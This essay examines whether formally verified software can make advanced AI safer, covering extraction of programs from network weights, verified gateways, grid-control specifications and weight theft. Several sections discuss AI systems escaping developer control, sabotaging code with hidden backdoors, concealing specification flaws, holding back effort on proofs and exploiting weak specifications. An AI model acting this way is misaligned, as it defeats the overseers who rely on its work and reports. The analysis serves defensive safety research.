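Experiments could measure how much a proof adds to a thorough AI search for vulnerabilities. The HACMS results are so informative because the red team attacked every vehicle both before and after the engineers changed it. ARIA's red team could do the same by spending a week attacking an ordinary SSH server that AI has already searched and patched, then a week attacking the verified one with the same tools.

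## Can what a network knows be moved into a verified program?

A verified gateway protects a power station without replacing any neural network, but a more ambitious proposal would replace the networks themselves with verified software. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) suggests using powerful networks to discover algorithms and knowledge, having AI rewrite these as programs with machine-checked proofs, and deploying the programs instead of the networks. Under a global standard, powerful hardware would run only code with a proof, and riskier uses would require stricter specifications. If this worked for everything networks can do, verified software would be a full substitute for verified AI, since there would be no deployed networks to verify.

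### Why a program might be enough

Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance when what a network has learned is moved into a conventional program, because they see the network's advantage as limited to training. A network's output changes smoothly as its parameters change, so training can repeatedly find and make small adjustments that improve the result. A Python program often breaks when someone changes a single character, so finding a good one means searching an enormous number of candidates. Once trained, however, the network is just one way of carrying out a computation, and they expect conventional programs to do the same work as efficiently.

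Moving a network's knowledge into a verified program assumes that a program of manageable size can express what the network has learned. The laws of motion fit in a few lines, but knowledge of what a cat looks like may consist of a vast number of small facts about fur, ears and lighting, with no short summary. A program could store them all, but it would be as hard to read as the network's weights.

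In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark points out that cats can't code, while people can turn a modest fraction of what they know into programs. He conjectures that this fraction keeps growing with intelligence, so networks close to superintelligence would be very good at turning their knowledge into provably safe code.

The comparison with cats is an analogy, and nobody has measured what fraction of any network's knowledge can be exported. Even if the conjecture is true, the amount that can't be exported could grow. Suppose a network has learned 100 facts and 10% of them can be exported, while its successor has learned 1,000 and 40% can be exported. The number of facts left in the network rises from 90 to 600, so deploying only programs would mean giving up more knowledge than before.

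Tegmark and Omohundro themselves noted in 2023 that humans are the only species that can export knowledge fairly well, so a network may need roughly human-level general intelligence to export its own. The strategy might then become available only after someone has built the kind of AI it was supposed to make safe. They proposed instead that a different AI system extract the algorithm from the network's weights.

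### Reading the program out of the weights

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), including Tegmark, tried this on very small recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry an internal state from each item to the next. For each task, they searched for the smallest network that got every test example right. An automatic method then simplified the network and converted it to Python.

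One network had learned to add binary numbers. Its internal state is a point in a continuous space, but when the researchers plotted 10,000 of these points, they fell into four tight clusters. Four clusters can represent two bits, which were the digit of the answer and the carry. The method tabulated how each combination of carry and input digits changes the state, then looked for the shortest formulas that fit the table. It found the schoolbook procedure, which carries a 1 if at least two of the three bits (the two input digits and the previous carry) are 1. The researchers proved in Dafny that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, although they had to do this step by hand.

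The method recovered a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which was given examples of inputs and outputs but not the network, solved 30. The method solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not, so the networks contained algorithms that the language model had not found. However, Michaud and colleagues had discarded every task that their networks could not learn perfectly. The method also failed on some very simple tasks, including finding the largest number seen so far in a list. It worked poorly when the internal states were noisy, or when the network stored information as a continuous quantity instead of separate clusters.

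By 2026, researchers could do something similar for small transformers. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) translates a transformer into RASP, a family of programming languages designed to describe what transformers compute. An exact translation always exists if one component behaves almost linearly, but the resulting program can be enormous. A four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string became a program of 16,201,616 lines. Removing everything that had little effect on the output left three lines, which count the characters and choose the one with the highest count.

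This pruning worked only for some networks. Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs shorter than 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, they could train networks that still worked on the longer inputs. They recovered short programs from these networks, but none from the networks that failed on the longer inputs. For 17 artificial languages, they recovered programs for nine of the 14 where the network worked on longer inputs and for none of the other three.

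These results give Tegmark's conjecture some support. If more intelligent networks rely more on general rules, more of what they know may reduce to short programs. But the results also suggest that the kind of knowledge matters, since an exact translation is useful only if there is a short algorithm to find. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, because its training data are so varied, though parts of it might.

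They also counted a recovery as successful if the program agreed with the network on at least 90% of random inputs, which is far from a proof of equivalence. Even perfect agreement can be misleading. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes replacing two components of a GPT-2-sized model with programs. After further training, the model answered every question in the task correctly, but it gave the same answers when the researchers removed both programs. Other parts of the network were evidently enough to perform the task.

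Full understanding is difficult even for tiny networks. The Alignment Research Center offers *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, as test cases. According to *AlgZoo*, the field is not close to fully understanding these networks, and fully understanding networks with a few hundred parameters would probably have to become easy before anyone could do the same for a large language model.

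Language models may speed up this work. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout. The models could analyse the weights but not run the network. Each wrote a Python program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

However, Astra had itself designed this network's strategy and encoded it directly in the weights. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights were nonzero, and the units worked like on/off switches. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games in the normal way, Astra could tell where objects were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked, such as which action did what. So models can already recover a program that somebody wrote into a network's weights, but they can't reliably recover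 one that the network learned in training.

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tests how well models can read a network's weights. The best model scored 0.93 out of 1, but some of the tasks, such as identifying the environment a network was trained in, are much easier than recovering its whole algorithm. The models were bad at telling a skill that a network has but cannot use from one it never learned, and the three Claude models did about as well as random guessing. This matters because anyone exporting a network's knowledge would need to know what the network contains.

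### Asking the model to write the program

A language model can also skip the weights and write a program from what it knows. Goworek and colleagues gave several models the rules and source code of Breakout and asked for a strategy, either as a Python program or as the weights of a small network. Their results can be set beside scores for networks trained by reinforcement learning:

| Breakout player | Score |
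|---|---|
| Trained network, baseline from an earlier MIT experiment | 25 |
| Network written by GPT-6 Astra, average of three | 457 |
| Program written by Claude Opus 5 | 580 |
| Trained network after careful tuning, from another study | 679 |

In the first row, programs score far better than trained networks, but Goworek and colleagues consider those networks a weak baseline. The program scores about 15% lower than the tuned network, though this estimate is rough because the two experiments may have used different settings and scoring methods. Still, a readable program can evidently come fairly close to a good network on a task with a few simple rules. Astra's network does well while ignoring the bricks completely.

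Models have also improved quickly at this. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, mostly failed to write good programs for the games, while Opus 5 succeeded by July 2026. This fits the conjecture that more capable models can express more of what they know. But the models were given the rules, so they did not have to put into words anything they knew only from experience.

Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write the weights of a small network that recognises handwritten digits, in a single reply and without tools or images. Astra designed detectors for strokes, loops and bars. The resulting networks classified 50% of test images correctly on average. Matching each image to the closest average picture of a digit was correct for 82%, and a trained network of the same size was correct for 97%.

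Astra can presumably recognise most handwritten digits when shown them, so it failed to transfer an ability it had. But it had no tools or sample images to test and correct its detectors, and a Python program would have been easier to write than weights. The result shows how much can be lost when a model has to describe an appearance from memory, but it does not set a limit on what later models could do.

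### Sorting a list

Sorting has a complete specification. The output must be in ascending order and contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. A proof that a program meets these conditions shows that its output is correct, but not how long it takes to run. Language models can write such programs with their proofs, so the program can be deployed without the model and nothing is lost.

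Tegmark and Omohundro nevertheless proposed sorting as a test for weight-reading methods, which would have to recover the algorithm from a network trained on unsorted and sorted lists. Huang and colleagues have now done this for a small transformer. The program they recovered starts with the smallest number and repeatedly looks for the next larger one. Given 10, 15, 4 and 9, it outputs 4, 9, 10, 15.

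If a list contains 4 twice, this rule would write 4 only once. The network may never have needed to handle repetitions, and comparing the program with the network on lists without them would not reveal the problem. Trying to prove that the program meets the full specification would reveal it, because the specification requires the output to contain both 4s. The recovered algorithm is therefore only a draft that has to be checked against the specification.

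With a complete specification, researchers can sometimes prove a network correct as well. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the weights of 15 small networks from descriptions in plain language. They proved 12 of these exact for every input in a stated domain, one of them after correcting a single number. One network checks whether a 16-digit card number is valid, and its proof covers all 10^16 possible numbers. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that a program is simpler for a rule used on its own, and that their networks are meant for special cases, such as hardware that can run only networks.

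### Controlling a pump

Suppose a pump fills a water tank, and a network has learned to run it when electricity is cheap and to store extra water before hot days. The specification is that the tank never overflows or runs dry. Any proof of this must assume a physical model that limits how much the pump delivers and how much customers use.

The exported program could contain a table of electricity prices and a formula that predicts demand from the temperature. A few more lines would stop the pump whenever the level is too high and start it whenever the level is too low, whatever demand the formula predicts. The safety proof depends only on these lines and the physical model. If the network's knowledge about hot days is wrong, or someone exported it badly, the company pays more for electricity but the tank still does not overflow.

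The company gives up any savings that the network achieves and the formula does not. The proof doesn't cover this loss, but engineers can measure it by running both controllers on last year's records. The Breakout scores suggest that the loss could be modest for a system with a few variables and simple physics. If the loss is large, the company could preserve most of the savings by keeping the network behind a shield, as with the hot-water tank, but then the program would not have replaced the network.

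### Recognising a tumour

The only specification for a program that looks for tumours in scans is a collection of scans that doctors have labelled. Whether a shadow is a tumour depends on the patient's cells, and no known formula can determine this from pixel brightness.

The network's knowledge can trivially be moved into a program, because a trained network is already a long series of multiplications, additions and simple functions that someone could write out in Dafny. Dafny could then prove that the program stops, never reads past the edge of the image and always returns a number between 0 and 1. With more work, one could prove that the program computes exactly the same function as the original network, which means it would also make the same mistakes.

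Using the labelled scans as the specification would not help either. A program that stored every scan and looked up its label would satisfy that specification but be useless for a new patient.

A readable program might instead apply rules about the size, brightness and outline of a shadow. Doctors could examine the rules and object to bad ones, which is an advantage over a network. But the program would probably be less accurate. The closest evidence here is the experiment with handwritten digits, in which a simple method of comparing images with averages made more than five times as many errors as the trained network. Tumours vary much more than digits. A missed tumour can kill, so replacing an accurate network with a less accurate program could make patients less safe, even if the program came with a proof.

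A more intelligent network might discover a simple rule that people have overlooked, such as a measurable pattern that nearly always indicates cancer. That would be a success for Tegmark's approach, because the rule would fit in a short program. But the proof would show only that the program applies the rule correctly, so clinical trials would still be needed to test whether the rule detects cancer.

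Many of the most popular uses of AI are more like the scan than the pump. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves point out that learned translators, image generators and chatbots outperform anything people know how to code. If people deployed only verified programs, they would have to do without these tools, or accept much weaker versions, until someone learned how to move the networks' knowledge into verified programs and specify what counts as a good answer.

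### Uses that need no network at run time

Proponents reply that the most dangerous systems rarely need a general model while they operate. In his talk, Tegmark imagines that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio invents a new algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station. Bengio would write the program and others would verify it, so he wouldn't need to be aboard to steer. Tegmark wants to treat powerful networks the same way, and thinks such controllable tools could provide much of what people hope for from AI, including cures for cancer.

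This reply is strong for the systems that Tegmark and Omohundro would secure first, such as nuclear weapons, biological laboratories and the factories that make AI chips. Their controls should do a limited number of things under conditions that people can state in advance. A powerful network could spend months looking for a better design, and the finished program would not need the network's general knowledge. If conditions changed, the network could write a new version with a new proof.

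The reply is weaker for tasks where the useful work is responding to something nobody foresaw. A household robot may find a child playing with a bottle of medicine, and a research assistant may get a result that contradicts its plan. A program can use only the knowledge that someone exported beforehand. The network could write a new program for each surprise, but someone would also have to write a new specification, often within seconds. If the network wrote the specification too, it would in effect be running the system again.

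General assistants are also valuable products, and a company that gave them up would leave the market to its rivals. Tegmark and Omohundro's hardware standard is meant to prevent this by applying the same rules to everyone. But governments and chip makers around the world would have to agree on what powerful computers may run, a more demanding agreement than the one on gatekeepers that ARIA no longer counts on.

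## Which dangers from advanced AI would verified software reduce?

Unless governments agree on such a standard, companies will keep deploying neural networks, and verified software will run alongside them. A proof about a program will then help only against harms that would require the program to violate its specification, not those someone can cause while every program works as it should.

### Attacks on computers

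An attacker who uses AI to search a server's code for flaws cannot exploit a flaw that a proof has ruled out, however good the AI is. ARIA estimates that attacks on code alone account for 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks. Verified software would not stop attackers who trick an employee or tamper with a delivery. In *The primary sources of near term cybersecurity risk*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, one participant thinks that hardware can in principle be fixed too, though more slowly than software, but that human users cannot.

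The same proof applies when an AI system attacks on its own initiative, because the threat model defines attackers by the messages they can send, regardless of their identity or motives. Researchers disagree about whether advanced AI will develop goals that conflict with ours, but a power company can install a verified gateway without settling that question.

An AI attacker may have different needs than a criminal, though. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* raises the concern that AI systems could copy themselves out of their developer's control and spread like malware. A verified gateway protects the power company even if nobody else installs one. But an escaped AI system can run on almost any computer, so stopping it from running anywhere would require securing nearly every computer on the internet.

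*Patching all security relevant open source software* estimates the cost of a project of roughly this size. In that project, AI companies would use their models to find and patch every security flaw they could in the open-source software behind the internet, as a precaution against an AI takeover. The median estimate is about $1.9 billion, but the 90% range runs from $31 million to $168 billion, and it is unclear who would pay. Proofs would give more assurance than patches, but someone would first have to write a specification for each program.

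### Errors in code that AI writes

Verification is the most direct remedy for bad AI-written code. ARIA's 2026 thesis claims that AI agents can now produce more code in an hour than a team of people once produced in months. It cites an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a job that would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. People cannot carefully review code at that speed, but a proof checker can keep up much more easily, which lets people spend their time on the specification.

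Proofs also protect against deliberate sabotage. Suppose a model writes a login program that accepts one extra password. The specification requires a valid login by an authorised user, so the proof fails, no matter how well the model has hidden the extra password.

The sabotage may also fall outside the specification. If the specification only requires a payroll program to calculate every salary correctly, a version that also sends the salaries to a stranger meets it. To rule this out, the specification has to state where the program may send data, or the company can run the program in a compartment without a network connection and rely on a proof about the compartment.

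### Theft of model weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. According to a summary of *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, most AI companies were at security level 2 or 3 at the time, while stopping the most capable state attackers requires level 5. Reaching level 5 could take five years of research and a huge investment.

ARIA's call for proposals includes the AI inference stack, the software that runs a trained model for its users, among the systems worth verifying. Engineers could prove a limit on how much data leaves the servers. If the weights take up a terabyte and a gateway lets out at most a gigabyte a day, copying the weights through the gateway would take about 1,000 days. The gateway only has to count bytes, so nobody needs to specify what stolen weights look like.

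The limit also restricts legitimate use. A gigabyte is enough for 200,000 answers of 5,000 characters each. A service that sends a hundred times as much text needs a limit a hundred times as high, which cuts the 1,000 days to ten.

Verified software also has to let some employees copy the weights, for example to install them on new servers. *Existential cybersecurity risks and AI* warns that a single mistake, disgruntled worker or malicious insider at an AI company could have consequences for a whole nation. A verified system could require two people to approve every copy, so that no insider could copy the weights alone. But it could not detect whether both had been deceived. Once a model has been stolen or openly released, proofs about the developer's servers no longer protect anyone from it.

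### An AI agent at the grid console

The hardest case for verified software is an AI system that already has permission to act. Suppose a grid operator gives an AI agent valid credentials for the control console, and every program involved is verified, from the login server to the software that opens and closes the circuit breakers on the power lines. The proofs establish that only authorised users can log in, that no message can corrupt memory, and that each account can give only the commands its owner is allowed to give.

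| Event | Do these proofs exclude it? | What else the specification would need |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider logs in without credentials | Yes | Nothing |
| A malformed message corrupts the console's memory | Yes | Nothing |
| The agent uses rights that belong only to an engineer | Yes | Nothing |
| The agent disconnects one line and overloads another | No | A load limit for every remaining line |
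| The agent cuts off a town | No | A limit on what it may cut off without approval |
| The agent does nothing while a line overheats | No | A backup controller that takes over in time |

Suppose two power lines supply a town, and each can safely carry 100 megawatts. At night, the town uses 80 megawatts, so the agent can safely disconnect one line for repairs. On a winter evening, the town uses 120 megawatts, so disconnecting one line would overload the other. The command is the same in both cases, and the agent is authorized to give it.

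The specification could prevent the overload by requiring the software to refuse any disconnection that would push a remaining line above its limit. Proving this takes a model of how power flows through the grid and accurate measurements of demand. Engineers understand power flows well, so a better specification could exclude this danger even though the usual security proofs do not.

A rule about cutting off the town is harder to write. Operators sometimes have to disconnect customers to stop a shortage from bringing down the whole grid, so the software can't forbid it entirely. A specification could instead limit the agent's authority, for example by letting it keep up to 20 megawatts of customer demand disconnected at any one time and requiring an engineer's approval for anything more.

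The proof is as simple as the one for the water tank. Let d be the demand, in megawatts, of all the customers the agent has cut off without approval. d starts at zero. The software accepts an order to cut off a further x megawatts only if d + x is at most 20, and reconnecting customers reduces d. So d never exceeds 20, whatever the agent is trying to do and however many orders it gives. The proof assumes the operator knows the most power each group of customers could use.

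However, those 20 megawatts might include a hospital's supply, so someone has to add a list of customers the agent may never cut off. That list might omit a water pumping station. Each rule prevents a harm that somebody anticipated, but a capable agent may still cause one that the rules don't cover.

An agent can also do harm by failing to act, and a filter that only blocks bad commands can't supply the missing action. For physical systems, ARIA therefore describes combining a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a proof about how the three behave together. If the agent ignored an overheating power line, the monitor would detect the problem and the backup would reduce the load. This protects the grid only from emergencies that the monitor can detect and the backup can handle.

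Requiring an engineer to approve commands adds protection that no list of rules can provide, because a person may notice a harm that nobody specified. But the software can guarantee only that someone approved a command, not that they understood it. An engineer who receives dozens of requests a day, each with a plausible explanation from the agent, may stop checking them carefully.

### Persuasion

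A verified program can confirm who signed a message and that nobody has altered it, which makes it harder to impersonate a bank or a manager, but it can't determine whether the message is manipulative. One commenter on Ammann's essay asked how anyone could write a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or a specification that prevents an AI system from exploiting it.

Another commenter suggested limiting how much the system can communicate, rather than judging what it communicates. The world model would assume that people can safely receive up to N bits from a hostile AI system. Ammann's proposal to accept only solutions proved to be unique would limit each answer to at most one bit, so people could safely use the system N times.

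For comparison, a 200-word reply takes up nearly 10,000 bits as plain text. A system that conveyed one bit a day would need about 26 years to send it. Such a limit might protect engineers who consult a dangerous system about carefully chosen problems. But the commenter admits that nobody knows a good value for N. The right value probably also depends on timing, since 1,000 bits in one minute may be more dangerous than 1,000 bits spread over a year.

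The restriction would make a chatbot useless, because people want its long answers. Verified software therefore offers little protection against persuasion in the products where most people encounter AI.

### Biological weapons

Proofs can more easily restrict the machines that make DNA than advice about biology. Omohundro proposes proving that a machine makes only sequences approved by a safety board. This would work whether a person or an AI system placed the order. But it would protect the public only if all such machines had this control, and researchers would need the board's approval for every new sequence.

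Ammann describes a more ambitious "civilisational immune system". Software would flag DNA sequences whose proteins might help something enter human cells. Researchers would develop antibodies against each protein, and DNA synthesis machines would not make a sequence if researchers could not find an antibody for its protein. Monitoring stations would look for the flagged sequences in the environment, and clinics would be able to produce the right antibody quickly. She says this is too hard for now.

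A proof about the machine's software would cover only part of this system. It could show that the machine refuses every sequence on the forbidden list, but deciding which sequences belong on the list would require biological knowledge, so the objection about world models applies here too. Hatfield-Dodds points out in his 2024 talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that nobody knows what all the DNA in the human body does.

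A language model can give dangerous advice in ordinary text even when the software that runs it works perfectly. Verified machines might stop someone from acting on the advice, but only if acting on it requires such a machine.

### Gradual loss of control

People could also lose control without an attack or a single catastrophic command. A company might let AI systems choose its suppliers, then set its prices, then hire its staff, because they do each job better than people. Each step might be reasonable, but eventually nobody at the company might know enough to overrule the systems. Specifying "people remain in charge" is at least as hard as specifying "causes no harm".

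Verified software could protect some of the tools people use to control AI systems. Engineers could prove that a stop command always takes effect, or that an AI system cannot delete the record of its own actions. These guarantees would be valuable in an emergency, but they would not help if the company using the system could no longer operate without it.

Verification might even speed up the loss of control, because people will delegate more decisions to AI if proofs make each one safer. ARIA wants verified AI to work in fields that now require people to oversee every step, and hopes that a small team will be able to supervise a much larger fleet of agents. In its 2026 thesis, ARIA recognises this danger and asks whether institutions can adopt the technology without losing the channels through which people keep them aligned with human interests. ARIA funds research on this question, including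 ways for the people affected to help choose the specifications, but whether institutions succeed will depend more on politics and organisation than on proofs.

### Is this AI safety work?

Several of these dangers would exist without advanced AI, since criminals already attack computers. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) distinguishes AI safety, which deals with unintentional failures, from AI security, which deals with deliberate attacks. By that definition, a verified login server belongs to security. But the agent at the grid console could belong to both, because if it deliberately caused a blackout, this would be an unintentional failure for its developer and a deliberate attack on the grid operator.

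Supporters of verified software still have good reason to count it as safety work. A hostile AI system needs some means of doing harm, and a verified component removes one without anyone having to understand or change the system's goals. This is useful because researchers cannot yet reliably determine those goals.

Proofs also let people benefit from a model they do not trust. The grid operator can install a program written by such a model after checking the proof and carefully reviewing the specification. AI control, a research approach, has a similar aim: it assumes a model may be working against its users and tries to get useful work from it safely. Ammann compares AI control with guaranteed safe AI and says the latter is meant to contain powerful systems, not to align their goals.

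Verified boundaries serve the same purpose for an agent that has to keep running. An operator can put the agent in a compartment from which it can reach only a few approved services, each with limits on what the agent may do. The HACMS hackers were in much the same position as an untrusted agent when they failed to break out of their part of the quadcopter's computer. ARIA wants to build such boundaries so that a successful attack in one place cannot spread.

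Proofs might also make it easier for rivals to enforce an agreement limiting powerful AI. Ammann suggests proving that a computing cluster has not used more than an agreed amount of computation to train a model. Each side could check the proof without trusting the other or learning its commercial secrets. However, the proof would not reveal a secret cluster.

Hatfield-Dodds disagrees about the label. In his talk, he called himself "broadly a fan" of using AI to write verified software, but said it was no substitute for working on AI safety. By 2024, he was on the technical staff at Anthropic and working on a doctorate that covered software testing and verification. He also maintains a widely used testing tool.

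In a comment under Ammann's essay, someone who is almost certainly Hatfield-Dodds makes the same point more bluntly, writing that improving software security would be great, "but it's not really an AI safety agenda." He later added that software security can be part of one. The attribution is based on the comment's reference to the first point of an earlier comment, whose writer other participants call Zac. That writer had attended the workshop on the guaranteed safe AI framework and turned down an offer to be a co-author.

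That first point, he says, is that proponents cite narrow, well-understood fields to argue that proofs are feasible, but cite the need for rigorous guarantees for advanced AI to argue that proofs are important. A proof about an SSH server is feasible, but it doesn't provide those guarantees.

ARIA's 2026 plan is less open to this criticism than the original framework was. It starts with cybersecurity and justifies this mainly by the damage cyberattacks do, so the work it presents as feasible is also the work it presents as important. But it avoids the mismatch partly because it promises less about AI itself.

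Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that society can avoid dangerous agents by using AI only to write tools. The difficulty of extracting knowledge from networks suggests that machine learning will still outperform conventional programs at many tasks, so companies will keep using it and someone will have to deal with the risks. A powerful tool is also easy to turn into an agent. A user can ask it which action would be best, have a robot carry it out, and repeat.

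Omohundro accepts that tools can become agents, but he sees this as a reason for verification. If anyone can build an agent, the systems it might attack have to withstand it. This is a good argument for protecting a power grid or a DNA synthesizer, but it is less convincing for persuasion or gradual loss of control, where there is no single system to protect.

The replies to the comment were milder. One participant agreed that software security is not a direct AI safety agenda, but said it would help with AI control. The participant added that AI systems good at mathematics might help with the more mathematical approaches to alignment.

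Another participant argued that computer security is "inescapably connected to AI safety" because AI systems can be stolen. In the participant's example, a company develops a fairly well-aligned AI system powerful enough to help slow the race to superintelligence. If a hostile government steals a copy and uses it to speed the race up, the company's plan fails even though it solved its alignment problem.

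Poor security can therefore ruin an otherwise successful safety plan. However, the argument assumes the company has already aligned its system well enough. If it hasn't, securing the weights prevents others from misusing the system but does not make it safe for the company to use.

### Why alignment still matters

The proof checker removes the need to trust whoever wrote a proof, but as ARIA acknowledges, how useful AI is for this work still depends on alignment. An unreliable model cannot easily get a false proof accepted, but it can cause problems that the checker does not detect.

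A model might not try hard enough. If it reports that it could not find a proof, the engineers may be unable to tell whether the task was too difficult or the model was holding back. The result is a delay rather than a dangerous program, but even a delay may be too much for a defender who is racing against attackers.

The specification is a more serious weakness. ARIA expects that as proofs become automatic, people will increasingly have to trust the specifications and assumptions. It also wants AI to help write and audit them, for instance by pointing out unusual cases and hidden assumptions. Suppose a specification has 20 omissions and human reviewers find 12. An honest model would point out six of the other eight, but a dishonest model could keep quiet about all eight. The proof checker would accept the finished program in either case.

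Engineers can reduce this risk by having models from different companies audit one another's specifications and by planting errors to see which models report them. But models trained on similar data may miss the same errors, and a model that reports planted errors may still conceal others.

Defenders have a reason to start early, given ARIA's doubts about how long models will remain steerable. If people verify a component and carefully review its specification while models are still fairly trustworthy, the proof will still hold when later models are less trustworthy. They would need to revisit it only when the component or its surroundings changed.

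### Do proof tasks train more dangerous models?

Verified software might also contribute to the dangers it is meant to reduce. In his 2025 interview with ARIA, Dalrymple said it would be a win-win if AI companies trained their next models on proof tasks, because both the models and ARIA's tools would become more useful.

But a model may learn skills from proofs that it can use for other tasks. A proof often fails because some input breaks the program, so a model that gets better at understanding failed proofs might also get better at finding flaws in unverified code. Most of the world's code will remain unverified for years, and attackers could use the same models. Any general reasoning skills a model learns from proofs might also speed up AI research.

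Ammann considered part of this worry in early 2025. She did not think that AI systems that could use formal methods would imply a hard take-off, a sudden and extremely rapid rise in AI capabilities, because early versions already existed and no take-off was under way. Claude has since produced a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so the fact that the systems of early 2025 had not led to a take-off is no longer very reassuring.

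A better reply is that AI companies already train their models on mathematics and programming, so ARIA's tasks may add little to what the models would learn anyway. ARIA cancelled its machine-learning grant for a similar reason. But this reply also weakens Dalrymple's claim of a win-win, because tasks that make little difference to the models' abilities are neither very dangerous nor very valuable as training material.

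Proof tasks could still be better for safety than other training tasks that make models equally capable. A proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests, so training on proofs might be less likely to teach a model to cheat. In Tan's experiments, the model learned to exploit weak specifications, which suggests that the benefit depends on the specifications.

Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model with the same amount of computing power, one on proof tasks and the other on programming tasks checked by ordinary tests. They could then compare how often each copy cheats on new tasks and how well it finds security flaws. If the proof-trained copy cheated less and was no better at finding flaws, AI companies would have a good reason to replace some of those programming tasks with proofs.
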